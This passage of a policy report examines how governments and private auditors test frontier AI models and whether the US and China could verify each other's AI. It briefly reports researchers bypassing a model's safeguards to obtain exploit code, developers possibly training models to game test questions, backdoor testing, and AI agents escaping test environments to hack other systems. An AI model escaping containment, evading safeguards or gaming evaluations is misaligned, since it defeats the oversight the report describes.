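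Among the other states, those with no frontier developer had the least to lose by offering support. Kenya and Latvia, for example, would give up very little by accepting inspectors, and under the September call they would gain access to expertise and some influence over models that they now import. Their support may be sincere, but it is not evidence of what they would do if they had more to lose from inspection. A few signatories do have something at stake, such as the United Arab Emirates and Norway, where companies are building large data centres for AI. If verification depended on visits to these data centres, those governments would have to deal with American customers who had never agreed to be inspected.

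France and the UK have more to protect, since Mistral is French and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Neither joined the September call, and both then signed a text that leaves standards and oversight to national authorities. This fits the view that states with more to inspect would give up more sovereignty by accepting inspection. But two cases are weak evidence, and Canada and Germany signed the call even though they also have AI developers. France may also have stayed out because Macron preferred to launch a French initiative.

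The American refusal is ambiguous for a different reason. Trump, Kratsios and Helberg objected to a kind of institution: a "globalist scheme", "centralized control", "supranational bodies". The INF Treaty, which a Republican president signed, was an agreement between two governments and involved no such institution. An administration that wants to keep its lead over China might still refuse a similar agreement on AI, but it would need reasons other than those it has given so far.

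Past statements about inspection have also been poor guides to what governments did later. Before signing the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union both dropped positions on inspectors that they had defended.

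## What national regulators and auditors can do today

National bodies would do much of the checking under any inspections that governments eventually accept. A foreign government relying on one of these bodies would want to know whether it has the legal right to see a model, the staff and money to test one properly, the power to stop a release, the ability to handle secrets, and permission to deal with counterparts abroad. No national body does well on all five measures. In the United States and China, the necessary powers and skills are spread over many agencies.

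### American testers who work by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main tester of frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. This autumn Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though NIST still uses the older name in places.

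CAISI has no legal right to see a model, so it tests under voluntary agreements, first with OpenAI and Anthropic and, since May 2026, with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, adds that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Few governments have that much experience, but CAISI's testing depends on the developers' cooperation. Any of them could presumably end its agreement if it disliked the results, and Meta was not among the companies with agreements.

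CAISI's operating budget is only $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to grow, while some of the systems CAISI tests cost billions to train. Anthropic has promised a lot of computing power for government testing. That would help, but the testers would depend on the company they were testing. A bigger budget would not be enough either, because no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. An administration that lost interest could presumably drop them.

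CAISI is also exposed to politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026). In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about those reports. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the pause has either ended or never covered foreign models. In November CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives someone attempting a task, such as a cyberattack. If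 other countries adopted similar guidance, a foreign auditor could judge an American test against it.

CAISI has a mandate to deal with foreign governments, but its terms would not reassure them. NIST tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI also tests Chinese models for hidden backdoors. Any government might reasonably want such testing, but Chinese officials would be dealing with an agency that publishes assessments of their companies' products.

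### Classified tests and a voluntary order

The Energy Department is better placed to handle secrets. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to learn whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Only people who already know how to build a bomb can judge whether a model's advice on it is good, and most of them need a security clearance to discuss it. According to Asia Society, the agency and the laboratories are the only parts of the government that have regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models. They also helped Anthropic develop classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and the method is reaching other developers through an industry group.

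Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, extended classified testing to models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether those abilities make a model a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and helps choose those partners. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the process and must consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Participation is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

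Keeping the benchmark secret is sensible, since a published threshold could reveal what American hackers can do. But another government could not tell whether a particular model had crossed it, or whether the NSA had adjusted it to suit an American company. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could pass unnoticed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is the foundation a mandatory system would need. That seems right for American law, but an international system would need a benchmark that other states could see, or had at least helped to design.

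### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order said it did not create a licensing requirement, the government took two models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

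Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. In its tests, several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and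 on 30 June it lifted the controls. Both models returned the next day.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one that covered every foreigner.

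The letter was an odd way to stop a release. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users, so a company that could check passports might have kept selling at home. The letter would not have worked on a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Read literally, it also barred foreign inspectors, so if Washington had already promised another government access to frontier models, it would have had to make an exception or break the promise.

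CAISI's role is also puzzling. If its researchers thought even the old safeguards were strong, whoever ordered the withdrawal either didn't ask them, overruled them or knew something they didn't. But the account of their view comes from Anthropic, which had a clear interest in reporting it, so this is suggestive at best.

### A licence in all but name

Other developers took notice. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI received approval for a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product is unlikely to treat a request as optional. The center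 is a liberal think tank and a harsh critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary preapproval regime.

In practice, the United States may have come close to the example rule that outsiders must test a frontier model before release, but other countries can't tell how close. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the American system would be incompatible with any treaty that lets foreigners repeat a test. PYMNTS quotes a complaint by Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system".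 Khan served the other party, but his complaint is hard to answer without published criteria.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with co-leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, which gives AI policy a leader with access to the president, something it had lacked. But none of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, whose staff do most of the testing.

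American states have gone further than the federal government in making AI rules binding. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and violations can be fined up to $1 million. But the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so the California officials who receive these reports could not negotiate over them with China or the EU.

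### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, has the legal power that CAISI lacks. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and file their models before launch, and a company that doesn't comply risks having its service shut down. By March 2025, the CAC had approved 346 services. Asia Society calls the filing system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI in China.

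However, the assessment mostly tests what a model will say. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model should decline at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. A regulator could learn from these tests whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party, but not much about whether the model can break into a power grid. The rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

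China's technical thinking about severe risks appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee and the state's computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 in September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. It covers loss of control, as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks by severity. Asia Society thinks it comes closer than any other Chinese document to an official list of frontier risks. But both version 2.0 and the third version, issued this September, are only guidance, and developers don't have to show that they have followed them.

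The nearest Chinese equivalent of an AI institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in public around the Paris summit of February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, but several members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked with the consultancy Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks. Asia Society finds no sign, however, that the members' evaluators work as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI does with American ones, or that they can test models under classified conditions. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American Entity List, which restricts exports to it, so an American tester might need a licence to send it software.

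Chinese diplomats have a clearer mandate than their American counterparts but little technical help. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on AI, yet it can't direct the CAC, the industry ministry, the security services or the army, and it relies on outside experts at Tsinghua University and elsewhere. Those experts can't commit the government to anything, but they know their Western counterparts well. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a senior figure behind CnAISDA, has signed several joint statements with Western scientists on limits for AI.

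This may change. On 3 November 2026 the state economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A law could give one of the testing institutes the right to examine unreleased models. It could also give that right to the CAC, which would probably extend its existing filing system, or create another agency with partial authority over AI.

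### The European Union and the United Kingdom

On paper, the EU's AI Office is the world's strongest regulator of frontier models. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself an offence.

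Even so, the AI Act does not contain the example rule. The developer of a model that poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it and reduce the risks, but can release it without the AI Office's approval. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. Most large developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The act also excludes AI for military, defence or national security purposes, and research on a model before it reaches the market. The AI Office therefore has the least authority over models that a company uses only in-house.

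The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, so it seems well resourced compared with CAISI. But those staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes European AI and prepares guidance on much of the rest of the act. The number who could repeat a developer's test for biological weapons is not public but is probably small. The office can partly make up for this by appointing outside experts, as long as they don't depend on contracts from the developers.

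The Commission can negotiate with foreign counterparts on the EU's behalf, and it already questions American companies about their models. Those companies have to answer because they want European customers. A developer that stayed out of the European market could ignore the AI Office, and a Chinese laboratory working for the army would have no reason to talk to it.

The UK is in almost the reverse position. By its own count, its AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, several times CAISI's budget. It publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use and works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on sensitive subjects. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so its findings can now reach the prime minister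 more directly.

The institute has no statutory right to see a model and can't delay a release. In February 2026 it still relied on access agreements with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but so far access has been voluntary. Developers grant it because the institute finds flaws they would rather fix before launch, and because refusing would be embarrassing. Both reasons would be weaker for a company in a hurry, or for a foreign one with little business in Britain.

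### Four smaller systems

South Korea has gone furthest among Asian democracies. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of very large models (10^26 computing operations or more) to identify and reduce risks and report to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Japan's 2025 law has no fines. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, while a small AI institute writes guidance on evaluation. Singapore runs its institute from a university and has published a testing toolkit, AI Verify, but has not passed a general AI law. In January 2025, India announced an institute that links universities and other research groups, and its official guidelines later that year recommended relying on existing laws.

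All four could supply evaluators to an international body or take part in joint tests between institutes. Only South Korea could currently penalise a developer under an AI law for ignoring a safety duty, and the fine would be too small to matter much to a company that trains frontier models.

### Private auditors inside the laboratories

Private evaluators now have some of the deepest access to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had received access similar to an employee's. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

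In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| Evaluator | Based in | Works inside | Who may publish | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | United States | Anthropic | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
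| METR | United States | OpenAI | METR | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Apollo Research | United Kingdom | OpenAI | Apollo Research | The same |
| Transluce | United States | OpenAI | Transluce | The same |
| Goodfire | United States | OpenAI | Goodfire | The same |

These terms are much better than those of a contractor who gives the client a confidential report. Evaluators who can talk to staff and read internal messages have some chance of noticing that the company gave them the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues regarded the difficulty of detecting this as a weakness of most current audits. Developers need to redact trade secrets, but a reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a training method or an embarrassing failure. Delay could matter even more under the example rule, because a warning published a month after release comes too late to prevent harm during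 that month.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks, which makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is. American bank examiners are public officials with a legal right to see the bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and no regulator would have to step in if it asked them to leave.

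Nationality is another problem. Three of the four organisations are American and the fourth is from a close ally, so a Chinese official might well see their reports as American assurances about American companies. Ownership can raise similar doubts. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, so a competitor of OpenAI has a stake in one of OpenAI's assessors. This probably does no harm now, but under a treaty each side would want to know about such ties among the other side's auditors, and neither government requires auditors to disclose them.

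### The five measures compared

| Body | Access to models | Staff and money | Power to stop a release | Secrets | Foreign counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | By agreement with five developers | $15 million operating budget | None | Leads unclassified tests; agreements also support classified ones | Yes, with a duty to resist foreign rules |
| NSA, Energy and Commerce departments (US) | Voluntary | Large agencies; number of model testers not public | Export controls | Strong | No settled lead |
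| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Required for public services | Not public | Yes, for public services | Close to the security services | Mostly through the Foreign Ministry |
| CnAISDA's members (China) | By arrangement | Not public | None | No known classified tests | Many contacts, no power to negotiate |
| AI Office (EU) | Required by law | More than 125 staff in 2025, many not technical | Yes | Must protect trade secrets; no military remit | Yes |
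| AI Security Institute (UK) | By agreement | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year | None | Works with defence scientists | Yes |
| METR (private) | By agreement | Six people inside Anthropic | None | Developer may redact | No official role |

Budgets and staff numbers are poor measures of quality, and the figures come from different years. A dozen excellent evaluators with early access may learn more than a hundred who receive the model on release day. The columns on legal powers are more reliable, but the CAC's power to stop a release applies to a different kind of danger than a frontier treaty would address.

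### Can bureaucracy be the obstacle?

Asia Society argues that the expertise-authority gap, where one agency has the skill and another has the legal power, will hold back the AI dialogue that came out of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing. It says mistrust still matters, but bureaucratic capacity "may be the more immediate constraint". Even if both leaders want an agreement, their endorsement will produce little beyond meetings unless they have agencies that can test models, define a threshold for danger and make their own governments stick to it.

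The main evidence comes from the first government dialogue on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff ran it, without institutions that could test or regulate models, and it did not survive the change of American president. Asia Society attributes its end mainly to that staffing. But the new administration dropped a great deal of its predecessor's diplomacy, some of it very well staffed, so the dialogue might have ended anyway. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need model evaluators for that because the statement contained nothing to measure, but an agreement that sets a test needs people who can carry it out.

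The events of June 2026 are the best argument against the claim. The US government had no licensing law, no published threshold and a small testing agency with a new head. It still made two frontier models unavailable to everyone within three days of their launch, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. If the government can do this when it is worried enough, its lack of institutions seems to be a choice. China could presumably act even faster.

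This shows that a government can control its own companies in an emergency, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could take part in verification. A rival needs a counterpart that will still be there next year and will apply the same test to the next company. If China had wanted an assurance in June that no unsafe American model would return to the market, it would have found responsibility divided. The Commerce Department had sent the order, the NSA was in charge of the threshold, CAISI had tested the safeguards, and the Treasury secretary was leading the trade negotiations that had produced the AI dialogue. None of them could have answered for the others. The order was also secret, lasted less than three weeks, and set no rule for the next model.

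A state can negotiate a treaty before it has built such a counterpart. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, about five weeks after the signing of the INF Treaty, and its inspectors were working in the Soviet Union that July. But the United States already had people who understood missiles, after decades of building them and spying on Soviet ones. It has some equivalent expertise on AI at CAISI, the national laboratories and organisations such as METR, and could perhaps assemble an agency within a year. China's testers are harder to assess from outside, and a new agency there would have to take over responsibilities from several powerful ministries.

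The dispute over Chinese audit files suggests the opposite. The American audit regulator had the staff, standards and legal mandate for years, but China kept it out until the threat of delisting, so what was missing was clearly willingness. The same is probably true of AI now, since neither Washington nor Beijing has yet said that it would accept any foreign check. Asia Society is more convincing about what would happen after they accepted one, when people would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous model and then test for it.

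In practice, it is hard to tell whether a government is unprepared or reluctant. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, and by July Washington had issued no matching statement. Asia Society takes this as an early sign that the American side was less prepared, but it might just as well have been reluctant.

Talks between the United States and China on nuclear and biological misuse of AI could help show whether the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of capacity or politics. Neither government wants terrorists to get AI help with these weapons, the Energy Department already tests models for nuclear risks, and China's framework lists the same dangers. Washington would have to let its weapons scientists discuss testing methods with Chinese counterparts, and Beijing would have to name an institute with the authority to reply. If both did so and the talks then stalled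 over definitions and methods, a lack of capacity would be the more likely explanation. If either government had the people but refused to send them, the obstacle would be political.

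## What governments do when oversight crosses borders

Governments have already let a small amount of information about AI models cross their borders. This is better evidence of willingness than a speech at the UN, because someone had to decide what to share and what to withhold.

### Testing among friends

In November 2024, AI institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not a founding member. The network's mission statement (2024) sets out plans to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The plans in all four areas include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can take part and still withhold any particular result.

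In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since it has mostly tried to work out how to measure what models do.

The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, was a pilot on a Meta model that anyone could download. The second, in February 2025, compared how models behaved in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, dealt with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other cybersecurity.

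Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks. The British institute led the part on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests for it. The testers took tasks from public benchmarks and gave them to both closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. They cared more about how to test agents than about how well these agents did. The European Commission said that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly affect the results.

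Two honest national authorities could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they allowed it different numbers of attempts. Suppose an agreement bars the release of any model that can break into a practice computer, and a model succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts. An authority that allows one attempt will probably report that the model failed to break in, while one that allows ten independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

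Joint exercises can settle differences of this kind before they turn into accusations. But they are still far from verifying a rival, because the participants had little reason to cheat. The testers chose the models and the tasks, and a bad result did not keep anyone's product off the market. Under the example rule about testing before release, a developer would have reason to train its model to do well on the specific test questions, which is easy when the questions come from public benchmarks.

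The network is more like the Group of Scientific Experts, which laid the groundwork for test-ban verification, than the IAEA. But that group included scientists from both superpowers. The AI network does not include China, one of the two countries that matter most, and the other, the United States, has not always taken part. The participants' report on the third exercise names all ten founding members except the United States. Its absence may not have been a refusal, since it had turned its AI safety institute into CAISI only the month before.

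### Two delegations at Geneva

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

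Each government then published its own account of the meeting. They issued no joint statement and announced no project. The Americans had complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese had objected to American controls on the export of AI chips. Nothing public suggests either side told the other anything about how it tests its models.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that the American and Chinese delegations came to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Asia Society instead blames the absence of technical institutions. Such institutions would have improved a discussion of testing, but they would not have changed what the Chinese delegation wanted. Singer's account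 seems to fit the two governments' descriptions better than Asia Society's does.

The talks had some success. Biden and Xi reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November, partly because nobody proposed to verify it. Verification would have required a foreign government to examine another state's nuclear command system, which any nuclear power would be extremely reluctant to allow.

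### One dialogue with two names

After Trump returned to office, the American and Chinese governments talked much more about chips than about safety. That changed in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement, but Geopolitechs quotes what Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told American television. Trump wanted "some guardrails" but found it hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent expected a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

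By July the two sides had partly swapped the roles they had played in Geneva. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, named Bessent as the American lead. China had not chosen its delegation, but one source said it wanted technical rather than political discussions. Analysts expected Beijing to ask about Anthropic's Mythos, how Washington would control future releases, and possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Bessent was complaining that Chinese models carried the watermarks of American ones, which suggested that Chinese developers had copied the American models.

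China may find it hard to accept the American aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and publishing a model's weights makes them available to such actors. Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models, so the two governments may disagree less than their complaints suggest. But a limit that Beijing sets for itself is different from one it promises to Washington, because Washington would want to verify that Beijing was keeping the promise.

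The talks began on 20 September at a trade meeting in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI. Four days after the meeting, Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

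The results came out in an American and a Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. In the American version, the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, they had agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Both versions included a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese text does not use Trump's term for the technology, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

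China and the United States published different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology. The difference is harmless in itself, but the two governments will find it much harder to write a shared definition of a "serious incident". They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

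### A channel without a threshold

Bessent described the incident channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. The commitment is modest because each government decides whether it has noticed an incident, whether it is serious and how much to reveal, and the other government does not inspect the model or the records.

Even so, the public terms omit most of the details the channel needs to work. Two months after the agreement, neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would count or what the recipient should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The report also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for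 an attack.

Some people in Beijing appear to want stricter terms. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, discussed the agenda for the November AI dialogue between China and the US in an article that Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article proposed that the two governments agree on how to grade risks, what counts as a severe loss of control, which incidents to report, how soon, and with what information. It also proposed consequences for a side that failed to report. That goes further than anything American officials have described in public, and it would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy. But the commentary does not bind the Chinese government, and it may have been meant to test the American reaction.

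The article also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested California could move first, since federal cooperation might be slow. State officials could compare incident reporting methods with their Chinese counterparts, but they could not make binding promises to China.

Singer would begin with a different subject, testing models for extreme risks. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave. Singer would have them withhold the prompts they use to extract dangerous information and any specialised biological knowledge the models contain. American developers would help officials decide what was safe to discuss.

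These limits are sensible, but they restrict what the exchange could prove. An American official who learned how a Shanghai laboratory organises its red team could judge whether the method was competent, but would not learn whether the laboratory had used it on its newest model or what it had found.

Singer also rejects any deal in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. That may well be right for American security, but it leaves open what China would receive for accepting checks. A warning about dangerous American models is worth something to Beijing, but probably less than the chips.

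### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such testing is close to the subject of the example rule, and no American official seems to have gone further in public towards discussing that subject with China.

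Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

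The most specific result concerned the armed forces. The day after the summit, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If so, they had extended the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to a much wider range of decisions, though how wide is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and only to major operations at another. A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. As with the Lima understanding, neither side has described a way to check compliance.

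It is doubtful that the dialogue itself met in November. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. According to a Wallstreetcn bulletin, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible. By 17 November the two governments had still not announced a date. A week later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) was still discussing what the dialogue should take up next, namely what developers must do before they release a system. According to a photo caption in the article, the next session was due in November. Bessent's account of the summit's achievements mentioned the military understanding but no exchange on testing.

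The leaders' conversation may have been the only discussion, or officials may also have met quietly. The September session got one sentence in a report about trade, so a similar session in Shenzhen could easily have gone unreported. Either way, neither government appears to have published a test method, an incident threshold or the name of a contact office as a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

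| Meeting | Who led | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | "Candid and constructive", with concern about misuse | "In-depth, professional, and constructive", with objections to chip controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | No formal announcement at first; Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors | Agreement to start a dialogue between governments |
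| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, then Trump and Xi | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November, incident channel | "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November, incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Undefined "minimum guardrails", and humans involved in major military decisions | Call for cooperation on safety and for human control of AI |

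China put its AI talks with the United States under its vice-premier for trade, and the United States put them under its Treasury secretary. Either official can make a bargain that covers tariffs as well as AI, which the diplomats in Geneva could not. But neither runs an agency that tests frontier models. If the dialogue turns to testing, CAISI and its Chinese counterparts will have to take part, and no public document gives them a role.

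Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building up its own supply. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers but could also make them harder to monitor, because a company that trains its models on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre leaves no sales or rental records abroad. Several verification schemes based on computing power would depend on such records.

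### European questions for American companies

The European Commission has gone further than either party to these talks, since it can compel a foreign company to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

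When the European Commission asks informal questions, the company controls most of what it reveals. The company chooses the documents and writes the explanation, and the Commission has to judge the answer without seeing the company's systems. A formal investigation would make it easier for the Commission to use its powers under the AI Act, such as demanding access to a model. It would also be the first serious test of whether the Commission can enforce those powers against an American laboratory.

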